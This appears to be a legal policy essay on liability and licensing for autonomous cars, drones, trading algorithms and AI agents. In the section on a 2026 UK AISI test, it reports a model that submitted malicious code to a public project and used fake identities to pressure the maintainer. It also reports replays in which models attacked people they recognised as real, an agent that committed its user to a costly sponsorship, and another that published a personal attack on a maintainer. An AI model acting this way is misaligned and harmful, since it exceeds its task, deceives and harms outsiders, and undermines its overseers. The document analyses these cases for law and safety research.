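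Research on other products suggests that liability's effect on innovation depends heavily on how much it costs. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers tended to spend more on research when their liability costs were moderate, and less only when those costs were very high. In the car industry, Volvo promised in 2015 to accept full liability for its cars when they drove themselves. Waymo owns and operates its taxis, so it has no driver to blame, and it has still expanded to more cities. Liability hasn't stopped companies from fully automating driving, although these examples can't show how much sooner they would have done it without the threat of lawsuits.

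Partial automation is the more serious concern because both the law and public opinion favor it. In the example, the partly automated car costs its manufacturer about half as much as the fully automated one, even though it crashes more. Florida Senate bill SB 1616 would have widened this advantage by limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowing punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. As Electrek reports, the bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

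It would be better to change how the loss is divided. Florida required Tesla to pay only its own third of the compensation, which left the victims to seek the other $86 million from McGee, and hardly any driver could pay that. A legislature could make the manufacturer pay an injured bystander in full whenever a defect in its system contributed to the crash, then let it seek the driver's share from him or his insurer. If it recovered nothing and a defect contributed to every crash, the partly automated car in the example would cost its manufacturer up to $800, more than the fully automated one. Drivers would still have reasons to watch the road, since they could be hurt in a crash, prosecuted, or sued by the manufacturer. Compensating bystanders in full would also reduce the need for punitive damages, which are the least predictable part of the present system and the part innovators have most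 reason to fear.

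## Deciding who pays: software agents

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, according to Yao, who takes the story from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. He ended up spending nearly €4,000 to attend.

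A self-driving car can't get its owner into this kind of trouble, because it only drives. A court can also compare its crash record with that of human drivers, but an agent has no single record to compare, since it may book travel one hour and edit a database the next. A passenger who names a destination leaves the car little to decide except how to get there safely, whereas Heyneman named a goal and left the agent to work out whom to contact, what to offer and how much to spend. There may also be more companies to sue, since one trains the model, a second builds an agent around it, others supply the services it connects to, and a deployer puts it to work.

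The losses are also different, since Heyneman lost money but nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. American courts generally don't let strangers recover purely financial losses from someone who was only careless, partly because one mistake can cost thousands of people money. For example, if a careless driver blocks a bridge, the shops on the far side can't sue for lost sales. Heyneman's loss came through a contract, and in most American states an electronic agent can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions.

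In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) separates people who choose to rely on an agent from people it affects without their consent. Someone in Heyneman's position can limit the damage by supervising the agent, so leaving part of the loss with him gives him a reason to be careful. But he can only be as careful as his information allows, and even the developer can't fully predict what the agent will do. Herbosch would therefore make the developer liable to such users but reduce the award when the user was careless. The more the developer told a user about the risks, the more care the user would have to take.

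Outsiders have a better claim to compensation, because they often don't know that an agent is involved and can't protect themselves. Herbosch sees a case for strict liability here, but worries about agents whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer and deployer. Suppose an agent produces $150 of benefits and $80 of harm, and its developer and deployer capture $60 of the benefits. If they have to pay for all the harm, they lose $20 and withdraw the agent, although society was $70 better off with it. This could happen, but it is a weak reason to leave victims uncompensated, because a government that wants more of these agents can subsidize them.

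### California's ban on one excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, deals with autonomy more directly than most liability laws. Under its text, published by Public.Law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained the reasoning behind the bill while it was still in the legislature. The committee regarded AI systems as tools and wrote that it "makes no difference whether the tool functions autonomously". In its view, the only question in a lawsuit is which humans or companies should answer for the harm. It doubted that anyone in California had ever used the defense the bill would forbid, or that the defense would have worked.

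The committee's example was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount afterwards. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused him the discount. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

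*Moffatt* is a sensible decision but an easy case. The chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt bought the ticket himself. The airline knew its own policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it. The ruling doesn't help much with an agent that does something its deployer had no reason to check for.

The committee accepted that the law of causation, which depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, may be hard to apply to autonomous AI. It also accepted that AI will eventually take some actions that its owner did not want and that cannot be traced to a human design choice. It quoted the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, which expected defendants to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably and thought the bill would block that argument.

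Under the final act, defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. TechNet, an industry group, had objected that the bill would amount to strict liability by taking away arguments about foreseeability and user error. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify its effect on other defenses. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), a co-sponsor, told the governor that the Senate's changes had removed the opposition. The law firm Baker Botts reads the act as ruling out only one argument and leaving the ordinary framework of liability intact.

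A shopkeeper whose cost-cutting agent defrauds a supplier can't argue that the agent is to blame instead of him, but he can still argue that no reasonable shopkeeper would have expected an agent to commit fraud, probably using much the same evidence. The act still saves victims from having to litigate whether software can itself be a wrongdoer. It also avoids having to choose a threshold of autonomy, because it defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and denies the excuse at every level. But it doesn't determine which of several companies should pay.

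### Europe's rule for defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. According to one of the recitals, which guide the directive's interpretation, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. This is much tougher than AB 316, which lets a defendant use the same unpredictability to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

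The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. But a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, though national laws may limit or remove that defense.

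The directive's main weakness for AI agents is the list of losses it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of restoring them, but a shop can't claim for a deleted customer database. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as savings that an agent sends to a swindler.

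A directive also works through national legislation, so if a country is late in passing its own law, a victim there generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Financial losses and losses to businesses, which agents seem most likely to cause, therefore remain under the separate fault rules of 27 countries.

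### A test that reached outsiders

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organizations in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs by the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5. In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Nobody had asked it to do this. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) confirmed in October that the incident caused no real-world harm.

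Several human decisions contributed. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, which was common practice in such tests. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended task.

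The model contributed as well. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that it had wrongly reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. When they replayed the situation with seven models in a sealed environment, six frequently went ahead with the attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they answered that it would harm real people.

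Because the attack failed, nobody has a loss to sue over. Suppose instead that a private company had run the test, the maintainer had accepted the code, and 200 businesses had each spent $10,000 removing it from their computers, for a total of $2 million. American tort law offers at least four ways to decide whether the testing company or the developer should pay.

### Carelessness

A negligence claim would focus on what the testing company did before the run, since no person chose the attack. Suppose that restricting internet access and watching the runs live would have cost $50,000. In hindsight, there was one serious attempt. If it had a one-in-ten chance of causing a $2 million loss, the expected loss was $200,000. Under Learned Hand's formula, the company was careless to skip these precautions because they would have cost less than the expected loss.

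But a court has to judge the risk as it looked beforehand. If a reasonable tester would have put the chance of any such attempt at one in a hundred, the expected loss was only $2,000, and the company didn't need to spend $50,000. After AISI's report, no tester can plausibly use that one-in-a-hundred estimate. So the first victims of a new kind of behavior may get nothing, while later victims of the same behavior can recover damages.

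The testing company might lose even on the lower figure, because it could have told the agent to leave outsiders alone at almost no cost to itself. When Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's notes on its own progress to include evidence that the maintainer was real, the model attacked every time. When they also added an explicit warning not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 trials. An instruction is therefore far from a complete safeguard, but a few minutes' typing is worth it to avoid most of a $2,000 expected loss. The victims could also argue that detailed network controls were practical, since AISI says it already used them in its other evaluations.

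Liability depends partly on how precisely someone must foresee the harm. Yao discusses the argument that AI misbehavior is foreseeable in general even if nobody can predict a particular instance. This seems enough to establish that the company had to take care. Yao objects that this argument doesn't help divide the loss among several defendants. That is true here, because the testing company and the developer could both foresee misbehavior in general, and each could say it had relied on the other to prevent it.

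The rule on financial losses is a more serious obstacle for the 200 businesses. They would try to argue that the malicious code damaged their computers. If a court treated the $10,000 bills as purely financial losses, it might reject the claims no matter how careless the company had been. A legislature that wants negligence law to work for agents should probably deal with this rule before it considers autonomy.

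### A defective product

A victim who sues the developer can argue that a model is defective if it attacks strangers. More autonomy strengthens this argument because less of the harm depends on what the user did. Unlike a lockpick maker, who can blame the burglar, the developer can hardly blame a user who asked for something harmless.

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot had allegedly contributed to a boy's suicide, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Even if other judges agree, victims of the imagined attack would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. They might point to Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model for which Järviniemi and colleagues had no attacks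 to analyze in these replays. But the researchers think this may be partly because the model more often suspected that it was being tested, and a design that is safe only when it suspects a test would not be much safer in actual use.

The developer would also reply that the testing company had switched off the filters, as a factory might remove the guard from a saw. This is a good defense if the filters would have stopped the attack, but a weaker one if the fault lay in the model's judgment, which was supposed to work without filters. The victims would need the developer's training records to find out which was the case.

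Herbosch makes the more ambitious suggestion of treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bolt. Sellers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, so the victim wouldn't need to propose a better design. The comparison fits a medical model that learned from mislabeled scans, but it fits the July test less well because nobody has traced the behavior to particular data. A cracked bolt also differs from the others on its production line, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaw.

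The European directive wouldn't help the 200 businesses, because they aren't individuals. It might help a hobbyist whose home computer lost personal files.

### An employee, a contractor or a dog

Some lawyers would avoid having to find a defect by borrowing the rules for others who act on someone's behalf. Employers have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. The exception is when an employee goes off on business of his own, which judges call a "frolic". A delivery company pays if its driver hits someone on the delivery route, but perhaps not if he was driving the van to a concert.

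In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Yao notes that the agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to write blog posts and hadn't read the attack. Under the employee rule, the operator would pay if the agent defamed someone, just as a newspaper pays if its reporter does.

Yao would treat an agent that drifts away from its instructions as being on a frolic, with strict product liability as another way to hold the developer liable. The July test doesn't obviously fit this category. An employee on a frolic has left his work for personal business. Software has no personal business, and AISI concluded that the agent had acted to complete its task. An employee who bribes an official to win a contract for his company isn't on a frolic merely because nobody told him to do it. By the same reasoning,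 the testing company should pay the 200 businesses. An employer pays only if the employee committed a wrong, and software can't commit one, so the rule needs an adjustment. A statute could make the standard whether the same act would have been wrongful if a person had done it, much as California's SB 53 does for crimes.

Under the rule for independent contractors, by contrast, a homeowner who hires a roofer usually doesn't pay if the roofer drops a tile on a neighbor, because the roofer decides how to do the work. Yao applies the same test of control to agents that decide how to carry out a person's instructions. Taken literally, the test would mean that a user owes less as the agent decides more. That works for roofers because the neighbor can sue the roofer, who may well be insured. An agent has no money or insurance, so someone harmed by an agent would get nothing unless the law let them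 sue the developer.

Whether that is fair depends on what each side could control or foresee. Heyneman could have set a spending limit in a minute. The developer could have made the agent ask before committing anyone to more than, say, $500, which would have protected every user. If the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most easily, the developer should bear most of it if the product offered no such limit, and Heyneman should if he had turned the limit off. The fact that he didn't choose the sponsorship doesn't decide the case by itself.

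The Children's Advocacy Institute compared an AI to a dog, whose negligent owner can't blame the animal. Traditional animal law is stricter. Someone who keeps a dog he knows is dangerous has to pay when it bites, however carefully he guarded it, and a California statute makes owners pay even for the first bite. The traditional rule would treat the July test as something like a first bite. Now that AISI has published its findings, anyone who gives Mythos 5 hacking tasks and open internet access knows about the tendency. Unlike the employee rule, the traditional rule doesn't require a wrongful act by the animal. But it makes the keeper pay rather than the breeder, although a developer has far more influence over a model's behavior than a breeder has over a dog's.

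### An abnormally dangerous activity

American courts impose strict liability on activities, such as blasting, that few people carry out and that remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. Sorting email with an agent won't qualify. Giving a skilled hacking model open internet access with its filters off comes closer, and most people don't do it, even if testers did it routinely. But courts tend to leave an activity to negligence law if ordinary care can make it safe, and better network controls would probably have prevented most of the risk.

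Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. His main concern is harm so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. Lawsuits do little to deter such a disaster, since a company can't lose more than it owns. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases where the same kind of failure could have done far more harm.

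Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 million. It also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a $2 million incident, an expected loss of $20,000. If a court adds $100 million in punitive damages for the smaller incident, the developer expects to pay one-hundredth of $102 million, or $1.02 million. That equals the expected harm from both risks together, so the developer has the right financial incentive to take care.

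The proposal directly addresses a problem that the other approaches mostly ignore, but it requires a jury to estimate the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. The right award is $10 million if that chance is one in ten million and $1 billion if it is one in a hundred thousand, and experts disagree about such risks by at least that much. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times compensation, and $100 million in punitive damages would be 50 times the $2 million in compensation. Florida's cap of three times compensation would allow only $6 million. Punitive damages also require that somebody suffered a loss, so the real July test, which failed, would have led to no award.

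| Approach | Effect of more autonomy | Likely result in the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Attention moves from each act to the permissions and monitoring set beforehand | The testing company pays if the risk was foreseeable and the loss isn't purely financial |
| Product defect | The developer can blame the user less | The developer pays if the victims can show a safer design |
| Employee | None, as long as the agent is pursuing its task | The testing company pays |
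| Contractor | The user owes less | Nobody pays unless the developer stands in for the agent |
| Animal | None, once the danger is known | The testing company probably escapes the first time |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Liability becomes more likely if care can't remove the risk | Probably no liability, because better controls would have worked |

The employee rule seems the best starting point for harm to outsiders. Under it, the injured person has someone to sue without a dispute about how the model works, and a deployer can't escape liability by supervising less. It also resembles the German rule for the keepers of cars. The deployer could then recover from the developer if the product was defective. A legislature would still have to decide which financial losses count, and it might start with the cost of repairing computers and data. But the rule would be harsh on ordinary people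 who use agents for personal errands, so it should probably apply only to businesses, which can more easily buy insurance.

### Records of who chose the means

The second step, in which the deployer and developer divide the loss, depends on evidence about what happened during the run. Yao argues that the agent's log can provide this evidence. It records the user's instructions, the agent's steps and any approvals, so a court can look for the point where the agent departed from its task. In Heyneman's case, the log would presumably contain a request for meetings but no message asking him to approve a sponsorship. Yao would also require developers to build agents that check their instructions for limits, show how uncertain they are, confirm important points with the user and keep these logs.

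Mukherjee and Chang are less hopeful because they think human and machine contributions often become too entangled to separate. For example, a user corrects the agent, the agent adapts, and neither produced the final plan alone. They therefore favor making the enterprise pay without proof of fault.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Mukherjee and Chang apply their rule only when the origin remains unclear after reasonable efforts to record it. Yao's view applies to the July test, because the transcripts show that the testers set the goal and the model chose the attack. Mukherjee and Chang's rule might apply to a long collaboration on a business plan.

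Logs are better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the models' full written reasoning, and they found explicit reasoning about harm in 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also justified its attacks with bad inferences, such as taking a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. A court should give such reasoning little weight if a lawyer quotes it as evidence of an honest mistake, because the same model often answered correctly when the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person.

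### When nobody can pay

All these rules depend on the defendant having enough money to pay for the harm. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 million loss. The expected harm is $1 million, but the start-up can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10,000. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on safety, even under strict liability. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the policy covered the full loss and the insurer could tell safe agents from dangerous ones. Car insurers have a century of accident records, but insurers of agents would at first have to rely on tests and rough categories, such as whether the agent can spend money without approval.

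Making the developer liable for a bankrupt deployer's share would help victims in the meantime. In the imagined attack, a jury might find the testing company 70 percent at fault and the developer 30 percent. If the testing company had only $100,000 and each defendant owed only its own share, the victims would collect $700,000 of their $2 million. If either defendant could be made to pay in full, they could collect the remaining $1.3 million from the developer. This rule gives developers a reason to find out whether their customers are insured, but it also makes them charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones.

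Missing records can defeat a claim even against a rich defendant. AISI had complete transcripts and could replay the July attack, but a small business may keep its agent's logs for a week, or not at all. The victim has no access to them in either case. A rule could require courts to presume that the agent caused the harm if the deployer failed to keep logs for a set period. This would go a little further than Europe's presumption against companies that refuse to disclose evidence. The rule should cover only agents that can spend money, change other people's data or contact strangers, because complete logs contain a lot of private information about the agents' users.

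Liability is hardest to assign for open-weight models. AB 316 covers people who modify AI as well as those who develop it, but it only stops them from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards and runs it from a rented server may be impossible to find. The developer can't switch the agent off or read its logs, and can fairly argue that the modified version isn't the product it released. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

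A court could hold the developer liable for releasing the weights at all, reasoning that it should have expected people to remove the safeguards. That would be reasonable for a model that can do exceptional damage, since the release is the last decision the developer controls. For most models, it would discourage useful releases because of a few bad users, and even a successful claimant would recover little from a university laboratory or a group of volunteers.

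## Deciding when to require a license

A lawsuit accomplishes little against a bankrupt start-up or a user nobody can find. The alternative is to require a license in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. An artifact's autonomy affects all four, though it doesn't always favor licensing.

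The effect is clearest for ability to pay, because copies of a program have the same faults. Suppose a company employs 1,000 drivers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a crash that does $1 million of harm. The company should expect about one crash a year, and assets of $50 million would cover even a very bad year. Now suppose one program drives all 1,000 vehicles, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a bad update makes them all crash. The expected harm is still $1 million a year, but a bad update would cause $1 billion of harm at once, and the company could pay only a twentieth of it. Because the company can't lose more than it owns, it would have too little reason to test its updates. A real fault would rarely make every vehicle crash, but one that affected only some of them could still cause more harm than the company could pay for, which is a good reason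 to check the program before it is used.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the product. A driverless taxi has cameras and a company's name on the door, so it is easier to trace than a hit-and-run driver. An AI agent on a rented server may be much harder to trace than a human scammer.

A company usually knows its own business better than an official does, which favors liability over licensing. Autonomy weakens that advantage, because developers can't fully predict what their systems will do, but it doesn't give officials any more knowledge. To license these systems, officials need a test that separates safe ones from dangerous ones. Autonomy does lower the cost of licensing. California has to examine some 27 million drivers individually, but one examination can cover every car that runs the same software, at least until the next update.

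Legislators can combine licensing with liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that officials can't tell how risky each firm is and that firms sometimes avoid paying for the harm they cause. Under these conditions, neither regulation nor liability works properly alone, and using both is generally better. The licensing standard can then be lower than it would have to be by itself, because the threat of lawsuits leads riskier firms to take more care than it requires. A license therefore shouldn't protect its holder from being sued, since that would remove the incentive to exceed the standard.

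### What governments already license

Several existing rules depend on autonomy, but they require permission for different things.

| | What triggers the rule | What needs permission | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's driverless cars | Technology meant to drive without a person | The manufacturer's testing and deployment, in phases | Test miles and a safety case |
| Autonomous drones in the EU | Flight that doesn't rely on a pilot to step in | The operation, and for the riskiest flights the drone and operator too | That the risks are under control |
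| Proposed US drone rule | Flight beyond the operator's sight | The operator and its flying area | More for larger drones and fleets |
| EU algorithmic trading | A computer sets the terms of an order | The firm, but not each algorithm | Tests, limits and a way to stop |

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026. A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then with nobody at the wheel before applying to deploy its vehicles commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, which the state had previously barred. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

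California also licenses some people. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a remote driver needs a dedicated permit, while a remote assistant needs only an ordinary driver's license. It makes sense to require more of the person who does more of the driving.

When public safety requires it, the department can also limit how many cars a company operates, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. The department must either grant or deny a permit, but it can vary how much the permit allows. For example, it could let a company whose cars drive poorly in fog keep operating on clear days.

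The department may revoke a permit if testing or deployment poses an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). This makes investing in a fleet riskier for companies, but a precise list of grounds for revocation would have missed some of what went wrong at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's cars had already driven millions of miles without a driver, so a minimum mileage requirement would not have kept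 them off the road, and a lawsuit would have taken years.

The EU's drone rules use autonomy as a threshold for requiring authorization. Low-risk flights fall into an "open" category that needs no prior authorization. *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that automatic drones may fly in this category but autonomous ones may not. An automatic drone follows a route its operator set beforehand, and a pilot must be able to take over if something unexpected happens. An autonomous drone handles unexpected events by itself, which requires more verification than the open category provides. Greater autonomy can therefore make a small drone subject to authorization even if its weight, speed and range stay the same.

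However, the agency's definition mixes up two kinds of autonomy, flying without supervision and coping with emergencies. It describes an autonomous drone as one that can cope safely with unforeseen emergencies. This excludes unsupervised drones that cope badly, which are the ones that most need checking. A better threshold would be whether the flight depends on a pilot being ready to intervene.

In the United States, a commercial drone pilot generally needs a certificate and must keep the drone in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, to make longer flights routine. The rules still weren't final on December 3, 2026, four days before Congress's deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The White House had been reviewing them since July.

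Under the FAA's proposal, companies would need the license instead of pilots. A certified company would have a flight coordinator who watches the drones and intervenes if necessary, but she wouldn't need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the agency's reason, which is that with more autonomy the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease". The requirements for companies would depend on the possible harm. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes permits for lower-risk operators and certificates, with a more thorough review, for those with heavier or faster drones or larger fleets. Restrictions would also be tighter where more people live below.

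The FAA received more than 3,000 comments. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that many operators objected to the emphasis on automation because it would in effect rule out direct control by a skilled pilot, which they considered a safety backstop. This objection is reasonable for operators whose pilots have good records, since a rule about autonomy shouldn't force them to use more autonomy. Others complained that the FAA would have to approve every flying area, which would recreate the waiver system the rule is supposed to replace. Operators of mines and construction sites wanted credit for fences and parachutes, which reduce the danger regardless of how many people live nearby.

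### Trading algorithms and the trader who clicks

The algorithmic trading rules in MiFID II, a 2014 European law, seem the most useful model for AI agents. They apply when a computer decides terms such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with "limited or no human intervention". Under Article 17, reproduced in *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, a firm that trades this way must notify the authorities, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders, and fully test and monitor its systems. An investment firm already needs a license to operate, so nobody has to approve each algorithm.

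ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, applies the rules on algorithmic trading even when a trader authorizes every order, because an algorithm has still set the order's terms. Regulators therefore don't have to decide how much the trader's involvement counted, as European judges had to do for bank employees in a dispute over credit scores.

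A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 supports the strict reading. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked more than half of it, and the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order. Share prices fell sharply, especially in the Nordic countries. The bank's system had combined 711 warnings in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. A firm limit on order size would have protected the market far better than the trader's approval did.

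The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Canceling doesn't undo completed trades, so it limits the damage only if somebody notices the problem in time. Firms must also stress-test their systems with twice the highest volume they handled in the previous six months.

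Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change. ESMA suggests that retraining a machine-learning component should count as one, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that buys its algorithm remains fully responsible for complying, so it has a reason to demand test results from the supplier that an official might have trouble getting.

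### How many miles prove that a car is safe

A license is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Cars have the best evidence of any autonomous product, and even that takes a long time to collect. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculates how long.

American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate, *r*, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−*rn*). To be 95 percent confident that the cars are no worse than human drivers, a regulator needs this probability to be 5 percent or less, so that a fleet with the human death rate would be unlikely to do so well by luck. *rn* must then be about 3, so the fleet has to drive 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and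 night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, would take roughly 11 billion miles.

The test would also reject many good systems. The same formula gives the chance that a fleet completes 275 million miles without a death:

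| Fleet's true death rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half as high | 22% |
| One-fifth as high | 55% |
| One-tenth as high | 74% |

A system that would halve road deaths would therefore fail to provide this proof nearly four times in five, so an official who insisted on it would keep many safer cars off the road.

California requires only 100,000 test miles in total for a light vehicle. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 99 percent chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. The requirement can expose a car that constantly brakes for shadows, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths, so the argument that a car is safe has to rest mainly on the safety case.

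Regulators can learn faster from injuries than from deaths because injuries happen more often. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do. If a state let a small fleet drive that far before allowing it to grow, and the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the state should expect about six injuries and would almost certainly notice the problem. The chance of a death would be less than one in ten. This is a strong argument for permits that expand in stages, though it assumes that a system which rarely injures people also rarely kills them. That assumption may not hold, because many deaths caused by human drivers involve drunkenness or speed, while a machine might fail on something as ordinary as an overturned truck.

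### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's figures cover 96 million driverless miles through June 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, 80 percent fewer crashes with any injury, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The distance covered is about a third of what Kalra and Paddock's test requires. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about one death over that distance, so the record is still too short to establish much about deaths.

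The evidence on serious injuries is better but still imprecise. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analyzed the first 56.7 million miles and found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 99 percent. Even a 39 percent reduction would be a large improvement. They also found 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 82 percent fewer cyclist crashes that caused injuries of any severity.

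These percentages depend on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. The researchers used crashes on ordinary city streets in the areas where Waymo operates and gave more weight to the places where its cars drive most. They also adjusted for unreported crashes, since the police don't hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own. Without that adjustment, an 80 percent reduction would shrink to about 71 percent, which is still large.

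The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers generally. The reduction was still 90 percent against people driving the newest cars with modern safety features. This second comparison addresses another possible objection, that Waymo's cars are new and well maintained while the average human drives an older one.

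The comparisons also count crashes that Waymo didn't cause. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and one person died. Counting every crash that involves a Waymo car avoids arguments about fault, but it means that even a perfect driving system would have some crashes. The main limits are that Waymo's own employees did most of the research and that the results provide little evidence about motorways, snow or other companies' software. A regulator can use the results to allow Waymo more cars in Phoenix, but a competitor would have to produce its own results.

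### Certificates for AI agents

No one has comparable evidence for AI agents, which have no equivalent of a mile. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" that would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at, say, level 3 and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Other agents could read the certificate before working with the certified agent.

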